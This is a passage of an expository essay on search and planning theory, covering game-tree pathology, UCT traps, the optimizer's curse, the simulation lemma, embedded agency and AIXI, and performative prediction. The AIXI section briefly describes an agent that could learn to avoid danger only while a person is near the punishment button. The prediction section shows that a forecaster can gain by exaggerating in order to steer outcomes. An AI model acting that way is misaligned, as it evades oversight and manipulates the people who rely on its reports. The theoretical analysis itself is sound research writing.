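Whether looking ahead helps therefore depends on how common each case is. Suppose, as in Beal's model, that the values of different positions are independent, and that the player to move is winning in the same share w of positions at every level of the tree, since otherwise one side would win nearly every long game. A position is lost only if both moves give the opponent a won position, which has probability w². So w = 1 − w², which gives w ≈ 0.618. Both moves lose in 38.2% of positions, one wins in 47.2%, and both win in 14.6%. The average error is 0.382 × 19% + 0.472 × 9% + 0.146 × 1%, or about 11.7%.

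The program would have been wrong only 10% of the time if it had evaluated its present position directly. Repeating the calculation gives an average error of 14.1% for a two-ply search, 16.0% for three plies and 19.3% for four. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Beal was surprised to find that minimax returned values slightly less trustworthy than the original estimates.

A program can misjudge a position without choosing a worse move, for example when both moves lose. But searching deeper can also make its choice of move worse. *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (1982) describes Nau's proof that this happens in an infinite class of game trees. Abramson explains the result with a game invented by Judea Pearl, in which two players divide a square board covered in ones and zeros. One player cuts it vertically and keeps one of the pieces in play, then the other cuts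 that piece horizontally, and so on until one square is left. The number on that square decides the winner. Nau filled the squares at random and used the percentage of ones on the remaining board as his evaluation function. Although the evaluation became more accurate as the board shrank, searching deeper still led to worse moves.

Pearl proved a related result about very tall, uniform game trees. If each position has two moves and the final scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the value of the starting position approaches 0.382 as the game gets longer, provided the same player always moves last. The positions one move later also converge on a common value. Abramson concludes that looking ahead near the start of such a game is no more useful than choosing at random.

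### Why real games usually escape

In real games, the values of neighbouring positions are related. Most of White's sensible moves win if White is a queen ahead and lose if White is a queen behind. According to *Pathology in Heuristic Search*, the most common explanation for why the mathematical models were pathological is that they lacked such relationships.

In the two-move example, let m be the share of positions in which one move wins and the other loses. If the share of wins stays the same at every level, the average error after one ply is 10% + 3.5% × m. If the two moves' values are independent, m is 47.2% and the error is the 11.7% above. If m is 20%, the error is 10.7%, and if the two moves always have the same value, m is zero and the error is exactly 10%.

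In this example, correlation removes the harm from looking ahead but doesn't make it beneficial. The benefit has to come from something else, such as evaluations that become more accurate near the end of the game. Nau tested the effect of correlation with a modified board-splitting game. He assigned +1 or −1 at random to every branch of the tree and decided each final square by adding the numbers along the path to it. Neighbouring squares shared most of their path, so their values were clustered. With the same evaluation function as before, the pathology disappeared.

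Pearl thought that better evaluations deeper in the tree were rarely enough to remove the pathology. He calculated that accuracy would have to improve by at least 50% with every ply, which almost never happens at ordinary positions in real games. But some lines end early, for example in checkmate, where the program can score the result exactly. A few such endings scattered through the tree make the positions above them much easier to judge. Abramson adds that varying the number of moves from position to position can also remove the pathology. The early models were pathological because they assumed everything was uniform, and relaxing any one of these assumptions was enough to fix them.

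Pathology still occurs on a small scale. Nguyen and Ramanujan report that Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, found it in some parts of chess and some variants of kalah. It was worst where players had many moves, neighbouring positions had unrelated values and the evaluation function could take only a few values. Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, argue that every game that either player can win should have some pathological sections, and they changed minimax to detect these and search less deeply there. The effect doesn't require an opponent, since *Thinking Too Much* investigates it in programs that find paths across maps from commercial computer games. But *Learning to Play* says it is infrequent in practice, which fits the long record of chess programs improving as they searched deeper.

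### Why MCTS can miss a short trap

The early endings that help minimax can mislead Monte Carlo tree search. *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) defines a level-k trap as a move after which the opponent can force a win within k plies. A minimax search of k + 1 plies always finds such a trap. Traps are common in chess, where about 12% of positions taken from 47 plies into grandmaster games contained one of level 5 or less. They are unlikely in Go, where the winner depends on territory across the whole board and no single capture ends the game.

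They tested UCT, the usual form of MCTS, on chess positions with traps of different levels. UCT scored moves from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win), so an accurate search would have scored every trap close to −1.

| Level of trap | UCT's score for its preferred move | UCT's score for the trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

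Only the level-1 trap stands out clearly. The level-5 trap, which loses by force, scores almost the same as UCT's preferred move.

Part of the reason is that UCT averages the results it has found, whereas minimax scores a move by the opponent's best reply. Suppose the opponent has 35 replies to a move, and 34 leave the player with a score of +0.2 while one wins the game, giving the player −1. Minimax scores the move at −1. The average over all the replies is +0.17, so UCT rates the move as good until its search begins to concentrate on the winning reply. That takes longer when the opponent needs several accurate moves to win. A level-5 trap requires three, and if only one move in 35 is right each time, random play finds all three about once in 43,000 attempts.

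More searching did not help UCT reliably recognize deeper traps within the limits of the experiment. Ramanujan and colleagues started UCT from the position after the trap move and let it examine up to ten times as many positions as minimax needed. It soon recognized the level-3 trap, but its scores for the level-5 and level-7 traps generally stayed above −0.15 because it searched too deep. With a level-7 trap, it spent nearly 95% of its effort more than seven plies deep, and sometimes went as deep as 20, although the opponent could win much sooner.

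In theory UCT eventually finds the best move, but Nguyen and Ramanujan cite a proof that in the worst case the time it needs grows faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree. AlphaZero's success at chess shows that MCTS can play well despite this worst case if a good network suggests moves and evaluates positions. A better evaluation function alone may not be enough. Cohen-Solal gave MCTS the same learned evaluation functions as the minimax programs, and it still did significantly worse in all 22 games. That comparison left out AlphaZero's version of MCTS, which also needs a learned policy to suggest moves.

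### When more MCTS makes decisions worse

When UCT misses a trap, its search hasn't helped enough. Nguyen and Ramanujan asked whether UCT could also be pathological, meaning that a longer search leads it to choose worse moves. They invented games in which every position is either won or lost for the player to move. In a won position, at least one move always keeps the win, and each other move loses it with a fixed probability called the critical rate. At a critical rate of 0 there are no bad moves, and at 1 only one move keeps the win.

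They proved that UCT can be pathological at a critical rate of 1 even if it evaluates every position perfectly. In such a game with two moves at each turn, the right move leads to a won position and the wrong move to a lost one. One ply later, all the positions after the right move are won, but so are half of those after the wrong move, because the opponent may blunder. The difference between the two shares of won positions then halves with every further ply, to 25 percentage points, 12.5 and so on. If UCT explores both sides evenly and averages everything it finds, the deep positions dominate the averages because there are far more of them. After ten complete layers on each side, the two averages differ by only about one percentage point, and the search may choose either move.

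The proof applies when the exploration constant C in UCT's formula is at least √(N³ / (2 ln N)), where N is the number of positions searched. For 100 positions that is about 330, compared with a usual setting of 1.4, so little about normal use follows from the theorem alone. But pathology also appeared at much lower settings in experiments, which used 500 generated games for each combination of settings and compared searches of 10 to 100,000 steps. At a critical rate of 1, UCT got worse with more search at every setting tested. At 0.9, it did so mainly when there were many moves and a lot of exploration, and at 0.5 the effect almost disappeared. Ordinary minimax with pruning also got worse with more search in these games, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 and above.

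Chess shares some of the structure of Nguyen and Ramanujan's artificial games. They used Stockfish to estimate critical rates in chess and found that 40–50% of the positions they sampled had rates above 0.9. This doesn't mean that MCTS gets worse at chess with more time, since the rate changes during a game and neighbouring positions resemble each other more in chess than in the artificial games. They left open whether real applications are affected, and advised users to plot decision quality against computing time before relying on MCTS.

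Two papers deal with other weaknesses of UCT. *Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT* (2026) says that the theory behind UCT's exploration bonus is incomplete, and that UCT wastes effort by treating a position reached by two routes as two positions. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) calculates what a search loses by keeping separate visit counts for actions that belong to the same group. Both concern how efficiently UCT finds the best action, and neither changes the finding that a longer search can choose a worse action.

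### Where searching begins

A programmer could turn Stockfish into a very weak program by removing one ply of depth, candidate move or evaluation term at a time. It would be hard to name the step at which it stopped searching, but two steps do make a difference in kind. Selection requires at least two candidates, because a program that generates only one has nothing to compare. If the program scores moves directly from the present position, without working out what follows from them, it also lacks look-ahead, which requires a depth of at least one ply.

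These limits are principled but very low. The Nim program meets both, since it compares three moves by the positions they lead to. It also has an explicit objective, so it arguably counts as an optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, even though it only does a few subtractions and a division.

Even the lower limit is hard to apply to a neural network. An image classifier may score 1,000 labels and return the one with the highest score. Hubinger and colleagues would still not usually call it an optimizer, presumably because the scores are its answer rather than a measure of how well each label would serve some goal. But a chess network can also score every legal move in a single pass, and those scores could be learned habits or estimates of each move's chance of winning, depending on how the network calculates them.

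Any higher threshold, such as 1,000 positions or four plies, would be arbitrary. The Nim program plays as well after checking three positions as a full search does after following 121,415 lines, so a count of positions would separate the two programs even though both always win from the same starting points. In a pathological game, the program above the threshold might play worse.

Measuring how much the search contributes may be more useful. Suppose a program chooses the best move in 60 of 100 test positions using its evaluation function alone, and in 85 with a four-ply search. The search adds 25 correct choices. With a better evaluation function, the same search might add only five, and on a different set of positions it might add 40. This measure has no natural threshold either, but it distinguishes a search that determines what a program does from one that hardly affects its choices.

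## Mathematical results on planning with a wrong model

A chess program's world model is always right, but a program that plans delivery routes or a robot's movements has to predict traffic or friction, and some of its predictions will be wrong. These errors do more harm than you would expect from their average size, because a search tends to select plans whose value the model overestimates.

Suppose a digital map is perfect except that it shows one bridge that no longer exists. A driver who picked routes at random would rarely come across the error, but a program that searches for the shortest route will choose the missing bridge whenever it appears to save distance. In general, a plan's score is its true value plus an error, so a plan can rank highest because it is good or because it is overrated, and the score doesn't distinguish the two cases.

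Programs that improve a single plan in small steps have the same problem. According to *CriticJEPA* (2026), a paper on planning with learned models, each step moves partly towards a better plan and partly towards a plan whose value the model overestimates more. Even a small error can misdirect the search if it changes sharply between similar plans.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and analysed it for business decisions. Suppose several options are all worth 0, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so each estimate is unbiased. If F(v) is the chance that one estimate is below v, the chance that all n are below v is F(v)ⁿ. For v = 1.5, F(v) is 0.933, and 0.933¹⁰ is about 0.5. With ten options, the highest estimate therefore has about an even chance of being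 above 1.5.

Differentiating F(v)ⁿ gives the probability density of the best estimate, n·F(v)ⁿ⁻¹·f(v), where F is the cumulative distribution of a single estimate and f is its density. The best estimate therefore averages 0.85 for three options, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The true value of the chosen option is 0 in every case, so it falls short by the full amount of the estimate.

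The options needn't be equally good for this to happen. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, proves that the chosen option is never underestimated on average, provided that each option's estimate is unbiased. Call the chosen option C and the truly best option B. C's estimate is at least as high as B's and its true value is at most as high, so C's overestimate is at least as large as B's. B is the same option whatever the estimates are, so its overestimate averages zero, and C's must average zero or more.

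The disappointment shrinks as the options' values move further apart. Smith and Winkler considered three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, again with errors of standard deviation 1. At Δ = 1, the best estimate is too high by 0.54 on average, and the decision maker picks the right option 73% of the time. At Δ = 3, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. These numbers come from their 2007 correction, which replaced figures that were too low because of a mistake in the simulation.

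The optimizer's curse is also weaker when the errors in the estimated values of the plans are correlated. If a company compares several ways to develop an oil field and overestimates the amount of oil, every plan looks too good by a similar amount, so the ranking hardly changes and choosing the top plan adds little further bias.

The curse means that the chosen option tends to fall short of its estimate, but choosing it can still be a good decision. When all the options are worth 0, the program loses nothing by choosing an overrated one. A longer search can increase both the shortfall and the true value of the chosen option. Suppose the true values and the errors each vary between options with a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of the best estimate is then true value and half is error. With ten options, the best estimate averages 2.18 and the true value of that option averages 1.09.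 With 1,000 options, these averages rise to 4.58 and 2.29.

### When a broader search does harm

A broader search can make the result worse if the additional options are both poor and poorly modelled. Suppose one action is worth 1, and the program's estimate of it is exact. The other actions are all worth −1, but the program's estimates of them have errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each error has about a 2.3% chance of being greater than 2, and the program chooses a bad action whenever at least one is.

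| Poorly modelled actions | Average of their best estimate | Chance of choosing the sound action | Average true result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | 98% | +0.95 |
| 10 | +0.54 | 79% | +0.59 |
| 100 | +1.51 | 10% | −0.80 |
| 1,000 | +2.24 | almost 0% | −1.00 |

With ten poorly modelled actions, the search usually picks the sound one, but with 1,000 it almost always picks a bad one, with a predicted value of about 2.24 and an actual value of −1. The rows differ only in how many actions the search considers. In every row, the model is equally accurate about each action and the search finds the highest score.

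The possible harm from planning with a wrong model depends on how large the model's errors are relative to the differences between options. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the candidate chosen by a search over N candidates is on average at most 2σ√(2 ln N) worse than the best one, where σ is the scale of the errors that vary between candidates. For 1,000 candidates, this limit is 0.07 if σ is 0.01, and 7.4 if σ is 1. If good and bad plans differ by 2, a loss of 0.07 is negligible, but a limit of 7.4 allows the search to choose a bad plan every time.

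The proof assumes that the errors average zero, that they are unrelated to the plans' real costs, and that the list of candidates is fixed in advance. Many planners break the last assumption because they use early scores to decide which candidates to generate next. Jia and colleagues therefore treat the result as a prediction to test, not a guarantee.

### The simulation lemma

In a plan with many steps, the overall error builds up from smaller mistakes in predicting what happens next. The simulation lemma limits how large the overall error can get. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits the first proof to Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh in 2002.

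Suppose each step brings a reward between 0 and 1, and the model predicts the rewards correctly but makes mistakes about the next state. At every state, it assigns at most a share e of the probability to the wrong next states. If a program follows the same policy (a rule for choosing an action in each state) in the model and in the world, then over H steps the two total rewards differ by at most

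e · H(H − 1)/2.

The proof takes three steps.

1. Run the model and the world side by side from the same state. Their random outcomes can be paired so that both move to the same next state with a probability of at least 1 − e.
2. After t steps, the two have stayed together throughout with a probability of at least (1 − e)ᵗ.
3. The expected reward at that point can differ only because of runs that have separated, and by at most 1 in each. The difference is therefore at most 1 − (1 − e)ᵗ, which is no more than t·e. Adding this up for t from 0 to H − 1 gives the bound.

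If a model is 95% accurate at each step (e = 0.05), the proof guarantees only about 60% agreement after ten steps (0.95¹⁰) and 36% after 20. At 99% accuracy per step, it guarantees about 90% after ten. The actual agreement may be higher, because a robot that takes a different route from the one predicted may still reach the same charging point.

In the worst case there is no such recovery. Suppose a machine never breaks and earns 1 at every step, but the model gives it a 5% chance of breaking permanently after each one. Over ten steps, the machine earns 10 and the model predicts 8.03. The error of 1.97 is close to the bound of 2.25.

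Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, use a pair of models like this to prove that their own version of the lemma cannot be improved. They work with discounted rewards, where a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps, so γ = 0.9 corresponds to about ten steps and γ = 0.99 to about 100. When the model predicts rewards correctly, the two bounds on the error are

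- original: γe/(1 − γ)²
- Lobel and Parr: 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − e)).

With e = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the original bound is 4.5 and the new one is 3.1, out of a possible total reward of 10. At γ = 0.99, the total reward can't exceed 100, so the original bound of 495 is useless, while the new bound is 83. The original proof in effect adds another 5% of misplaced probability at each step indefinitely, so the total eventually passes 100%. Lobel and Parr avoid this by tracking how much probability the model still places correctly, since only that much can still be misplaced. Even under the new bound, a model that is 95% accurate at each step could be wrong about most of the value of a long plan.

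The lemma also limits how much a planner can lose by choosing the policy its model rates highest. Suppose the model's estimate of each policy's value is off by at most d. If the estimate is d too high for the chosen policy and d too low for the best one, the chosen policy can be up to 2d worse. If the gap were larger, the best policy would have had the higher estimate. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) adds that the planner is certain to choose the best option if it is more than 2d better than the next one.

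This guarantee holds however many policies the planner compares because d has to cover the worst error about any policy, so it does not contradict the optimizer's curse. Learned models rarely have a known limit of this kind. Developers usually measure a model's average error on data that some earlier policy collected. For this situation, the survey gives a second version of the lemma, which adds a term for how far the new policy departs from the earlier one. A powerful search can make that term large by finding plans that nobody has tried.

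### Why a wrong model favours a shorter horizon

If predictions get worse the further ahead they look, a planner might do better by ignoring the distant future, even when it matters. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, show this can happen when the model comes from limited data. They judge the results with the true discount factor, γ_eval, but let the planner use a smaller one, γ. If no reward exceeds R, the planner's loss is at most the sum of two terms.

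- The cost of short-sightedness is R(γ_eval − γ)/((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)). It falls to zero as γ approaches γ_eval.
- The cost of the model's errors is 2R/(1 − γ)² multiplied by √(ln(2SAΠ/δ)/(2n)). Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions, n the number of observations of each action in each state, and δ the chance that the bound fails. Π is the number of policies that could be optimal for some model with the same rewards.

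The second term grows with γ partly because Π does. At γ = 0, the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so only one policy can be optimal (if there are no ties). As γ approaches 1, Π rises to at least A^(S−2) under mild conditions. With two actions and ten states, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. Jiang and colleagues compare this with overfitting in statistics, where a flexible curve fits the noise in a small sample. A long horizon gives the planner more policies to choose from, so it is more likely to find one that scores well because of the model's errors.

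One experiment used 1,000 randomly generated problems with ten states and two actions. The true discount factor was 0.99, a horizon of about 100 steps. For each problem, 1,000 models were built from each amount of data, which ranged from 5 to 50 short runs of random actions. On average, the best planning discount factor was no higher than about 0.65, a horizon of less than three steps, and it rose with the amount of data. As the planning horizon grew, the loss first fell and then rose, forming the typical U-shaped curve.

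UCT showed a similar pattern on a problem in which a rover collects rock samples. The simulator was accurate, but UCT could only roughly estimate the consequences of each action from a limited number of sampled runs. It earned the most reward at an intermediate search depth, and the best depth increased as the number of runs rose from 5,000 to 20,000 and then 100,000.

The bound predicts the direction of the effect much better than its size. With R = 1 and γ_eval = 0.99, the first term alone is 98 at γ = 0.5, although no policy could lose more than 100. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, criticize the bound as loose because it ignores the structure of the problem. Their own bound also depends on how much actions can change the next state and how much the value differs between states. If actions barely affect the next state, as with some recommendation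 systems, planning with a short horizon loses little value. Their results also suggest that short horizons may be especially useful when the planner can't see the full state.

But a short horizon isn't always safe. If the only reward comes after 20 steps, a planner that looks three steps ahead won't initially favour actions that lead to it. Jiang and colleagues suggest choosing the horizon by cross-validation, which means building a model from part of the data and testing its plans on a model built from the rest. In their random problems, this did nearly as well as the best fixed horizon for every amount of data.

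### Re-planning from fresh observations

A planner can also keep a long horizon but carry out only the first step of each plan, observe the result and plan again. Each new plan then starts from the real state, so past prediction errors don't accumulate in its starting point. The 60% figure for ten steps assumes that nobody checks the prediction along the way.

Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AdaReP*, calculate how much a planner can lose by re-planning less often. Let L be the most by which one step can magnify a small deviation, and suppose the planner re-plans every m steps. One term in their bound is the total prediction error multiplied by up to m·L²ᵐ. If L is 1.2, this multiplier is at most 1.4 when the planner re-plans at every step, and at most 31 when it re-plans every five. Their example of a sensitive situation is opening a door near its hinge, where a small hand movement changes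 the door's angle a lot.

These results hold only if the world responds smoothly to small changes and the errors are small enough to keep the system near the best path. Re-planning also works only if the system observes its mistake in time to correct it. It helps a driver who reaches a missing bridge and can turn round, but not a robot that has already dropped a glass.

Even with good observations, the optimizer's curse can return at each new plan. In the example with 1,000 bad actions, about 23 have estimates above 1. If the program crosses each one off after trying it, it will reach the sound action after about 23 bad results. But it will almost never reach the sound action if it learns nothing from the results and makes new estimates with new random errors each time. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) describes a similar pattern in simulated robots, where plans that looked good at first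 did not hold up after re-planning.

### Pessimism about uncertain options

To guard against mistakes in advance, a pessimistic planner subtracts from each option's estimated value a penalty proportional to the estimate's uncertainty. It then chooses the option with the highest remaining score. Ben-Haim derives such a rule by assuming that every value is as low as a given margin of error allows.

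In the example with 1,000 bad actions, the sound action has no penalty because the program knows its value. Penalizing each bad action by one standard deviation still leaves a 74% chance of choosing one of them. A penalty of two standard deviations reduces the chance to 3%, and a penalty of three reduces it to 0.03%. A penalty large enough for ten options may be too small for 1,000, since a larger set contains more extreme errors.

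Pessimism also improves the guarantee from the simulation lemma. Suppose the model's error about each plan's value is no larger than that plan's penalty. The chosen plan is then worth at least its penalized score, which is at least as high as the best plan's penalized score. The best plan's penalized score is below its true value by at most twice its penalty, so the planner loses at most that much. Without pessimism, the loss could be twice the largest error about any plan, including plans whose value the model predicts poorly.

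Penalizing uncertain options works only if the planner can identify where its model is unreliable and a good plan exists where the model is reliable. Giving every option the same penalty leaves the ranking unchanged. If the program in the example estimated the standard deviation of its errors at 0.1, subtracting three standard deviations would make almost no difference. Pessimism can also rule out good options. If one of the uncertain actions were really worth 3, a penalty of three standard deviations would make the program rank the sound action, worth 1, above it about 84% of the time.

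Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which combines each estimate with the decision maker's prior beliefs. Suppose the program's prior for the value of poorly modelled actions has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. Since the errors also have a standard deviation of 1, the correction moves each estimate halfway to −1. An estimate of 2.24 becomes 0.62, and the chance of choosing a bad action falls to 3%. But if the prior mean is 0, the same estimate becomes 1.12 and the chance is 74%. The correction removes the expected disappointment if the prior is correct, but Ben-Haim points out that it is unclear where the prior should come from.

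### Ensembles of models

An ensemble is a group of models trained separately for the same task. The planner can average their predictions, which reduces errors that differ from model to model. If four models make independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.5. In the example with 1,000 bad actions, averaging the four models reduces the chance of choosing a bad one from almost 100% to 3%.

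The benefit is much smaller if the models make the same mistakes. Suppose half the variance of each error is common to all the models. However many models the planner averages, the remaining error has a standard deviation of at least 0.71, and the chance of choosing a bad action is still at least 90%. Jia and colleagues find the same limit when they average recorded demonstrations instead of models. Averaging more demonstrations cancels out the random differences between them but not any error they share.

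A planner can also treat disagreement between the models as a measure of uncertainty and be more pessimistic where they disagree. This helps if the models disagree where they are wrong, which is more likely if they were trained on different data. If every map in the ensemble predates the bridge's demolition, they will all show the same route across it, and the planner will have no disagreement to penalize.

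## Theory of searchers that leave their own influence out of the model

A model can fit all the data collected so far and still make wrong predictions once people act on its output, because their actions change what happens. Suppose 100 drivers commute between two towns. Road A takes 20 minutes plus 0.3 minutes for each car on it, and road B always takes 30 minutes. A route planner that measures both roads before rush hour and treats traffic as fixed predicts 20 minutes for A and 30 for B, so it sends all 100 drivers to A, where the trip then takes 50 minutes.

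If n drivers take A, the average time is

[n(20 + 0.3n) + 30(100 − n)] / 100 = 30 − 0.1n + 0.003n² minutes.

The average travel time is lowest, at about 29.2 minutes, when 17 drivers take A. A longer search wouldn't lead the planner to that answer, because sending everyone to A is the best plan in its model. New measurements don't help. The next day the planner sees 50 minutes for A and 30 for B, so it sends everyone to B. That empties A, so on the third day it sends them all back. Over time the drivers average 40 minutes, ten more than if they had all stayed on B.

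### The boundary between agent and environment

The planner treats itself as separate from the traffic. Many theories of rational action likewise separate the agent from its environment, with only observations and actions passing between them. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls such agents dualistic. Its example is Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, he can hold the whole game in his head, and nothing in the game can change his brain. The paper contrasts him with Emmy, who is playing real life. She is part of the world she wants to change, so she is too small to store a complete model of it. She is also made of the same material as everything else, so the world can change how she thinks.

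A searcher that assumes the boundary between its computation and the world can miss influence in both directions. The world can affect the computation, for example through heat, damage or someone editing its memory. *The ground of optimization* points out that a self-driving car may recover if someone moves it to another part of the road, but not if someone changes critical code in its computer. The computation can also affect the world in ways other than its official action. The route planner's official action is to give each driver a route, and its model covers that driver's journey but not the delay it causes everyone else. A chess engine also leaves out such effects, but only because its domain is closed and contains nothing except the game.

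### AIXI and the anvil problem

The boundary can cause trouble even when the search is perfect and the model extremely flexible, as in AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate. Each environment starts with a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it, so an environment that needs ten more bits gets about a thousandth of the weight. At each step AIXI updates the weights to fit what it has observed, looks ahead through every possible sequence of actions and observations, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

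No computer can carry out this calculation exactly. No program can therefore generate an environment that contains AIXI, so AIXI gives such an environment no weight. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that the same is true if the environment contains a second AIXI agent. A limited version called AIXItl considers only programs of up to l bits that run for up to t steps. It could run on a large enough computer, but it needs roughly t·2ˡ steps, which is too many for it to be one of its own hypotheses.

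*Anvil Problem* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's conclusion that both versions of AIXI would at some point "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens". AIXI could predict in detail what the anvil would do to its computer's metal case. But when planning ahead, it assumes it will keep choosing the best action at every later step, and in none of its hypotheses can a smashed computer change that.

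*The Problem with AIXI*, a mock dialogue between a defender and a critic, examines several fixes. The defender suggests giving AIXI a sensor that reads its own transistors. The critic replies that AIXI would learn to predict the readings but would still calculate its future actions as if its memory were safe. The defender then suggests that a person press a punishment button whenever AIXI gets close to something dangerous. This would teach AIXI what the person punishes, which may not include unfamiliar dangers. AIXI might also learn that punishment only comes when a hand is near the button, and return to the danger when nobody is there.

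A more promising repair has AIXI recalculate what it should have done in the past instead of looking up what it did. If engineers interfere with its circuits, the movements it observes will differ from the ones it calculates, and it can attribute the difference to something in the environment that sometimes alters its movements. After enough harmless interference, AIXI could infer that crushing the computer would permanently disrupt its movements. It would then avoid the anvil without representing itself as a computer. The argument depends on engineers preparing AIXI carefully, and on a good approximation of AIXI behaving like the ideal.

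Researchers also dispute whether AIXI can represent its own death. Its probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it will die. The paper proves that this estimate falls towards zero as AIXI continues to survive, whatever the true risk.

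To see why, suppose an agent initially considers two environments equally likely, one that is safe and one that carries a 10% risk of death at every step. The chance of surviving 50 steps in the dangerous environment is about 0.5%, so an agent that has survived them will consider the safe environment about 194 times as likely. It would reach the same conclusion if the environment were dangerous and it had been lucky. But AIXI may still assign a high risk of death to actions it hasn't taken, so the proof doesn't imply that it would drop the anvil. Martin and colleagues also show that, because death counts as a reward of 0, an agent that knows its environment tries to avoid death if rewards run from 0 to 1 and seeks it if they run from −1 to 0.

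### Agents that appear in their own models

An agent that includes itself in its model faces a different problem, which *Embedded Agency* illustrates with a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent knows its own program and searches for proofs about what it would receive for each choice. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing". If the agent finds a proof of P, it takes the $5.

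1. Suppose the agent proves P. It takes the $5, so the first half of P is true.
2. The second half is about something the agent doesn't do. Logic counts any "if" statement as true when its condition is false, so P as a whole is true.
3. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the agent can prove this as well.
4. Löb's theorem says that whenever a system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, it can prove the statement itself. Given enough time, the agent proves P and takes the $5.

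An agent that looks for the shortest proofs first would take the $10 here, but in a less predictable world, the misleading proof might be the shortest. Adding a little uncertainty doesn't reliably help. An agent that is sure it will turn left unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits may expect disaster if it turns right, because it associates turning right with damage. Occasionally choosing at random works better, since an agent that faces similar choices many times can learn what each option leads to.

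The route planner needs none of this, because it doesn't have to reason about its own program. It only needs the formula for how traffic affects travel time. An agent that might damage itself or meet copies of itself needs more than a formula of that kind.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, review several versions of AIXI that go further. In reflective AIXI, from 2015, the agent and the programs in its hypotheses can consult the same oracle, a device that answers questions about programs, including programs that use it. The agent is then no harder to compute than the worlds it considers, so those worlds can include it. Wyeth and Hutter favour this approach, partly because a program could approximate it, with answers that improve the longer the program runs. But the theory assumes unlimited computing power, and they say it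 is unclear how the theory handles an agent that improves itself. Self-AIXI, from 2023, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment, and plans only one step ahead.

Wyeth and Hutter study joint AIXI, which models its actions and observations together, as if a single unknown program produced both. In a very simple environment where each observation repeats the agent's last action, joint AIXI never reliably learns this rule for some sequences of actions. However, Wyeth and Hutter pick these actions adversarially in their proof, and the agent might never choose them. If its probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, joint AIXI eventually learns to predict any deterministic environment. Whether the same holds for environments with randomness is an open problem.

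### Stable and optimal predictions

When people act on a prediction from a program that learns from data, the prediction can influence the outcome it is about. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ be a model's parameters, D(θ) the distribution of data that results from using the model, and ℓ(z; θ) the model's loss on an example z. A model can be best in two ways.

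- An optimal model has the lowest average loss on the data that it brings about. As θ varies, both the predictions and D(θ) change.
- A stable model has the lowest average loss on the data from its own use, with that data held fixed. Retraining on the data would return the same model.

When about 33 drivers take road A, both roads take 30 minutes, so a planner that treats the times as fixed has no reason to move anyone. This plan is stable, but the average travel time is still 30 minutes, the same as if everyone took road B. With 17 drivers on A, that road takes 25.1 minutes, so the same planner would send more cars there, although this would raise the average.

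Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the coin has a 70% chance of landing heads when the forecast is 50%, and each additional percentage point in the forecast raises that chance by 0.2 percentage points.

| Forecaster | Forecast of heads | Actual chance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its influence | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
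| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable forecast is exactly right. The optimal forecast exaggerates, but it also makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. A forecaster that fully accounts for its influence can therefore have a reason to use that influence.

### When repeated retraining converges

Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

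ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how far the data can shift for a given change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

Suppose a website forecasts the travel time on road A, and each day's forecast is the previous day's actual time. If the forecast is 30 minutes, about 33 drivers take A and the forecast comes true. Suppose also that each extra minute in the forecast puts off two drivers, which shortens the journey by 0.6 minutes. A forecast of 25 minutes then leads to a journey of 33 minutes, and the next two journeys take 28.2 and about 31.1 minutes, so the forecasts converge to 30. If each extra minute instead puts off four drivers, the forecast's distance from 30 grows by 20%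 a day until the forecasts alternate between 20 and 42 minutes. With squared error as the loss, γ and β are equal, so the limit on ε is 1. In the first case ε is 0.6, and in the second it is 1.2.

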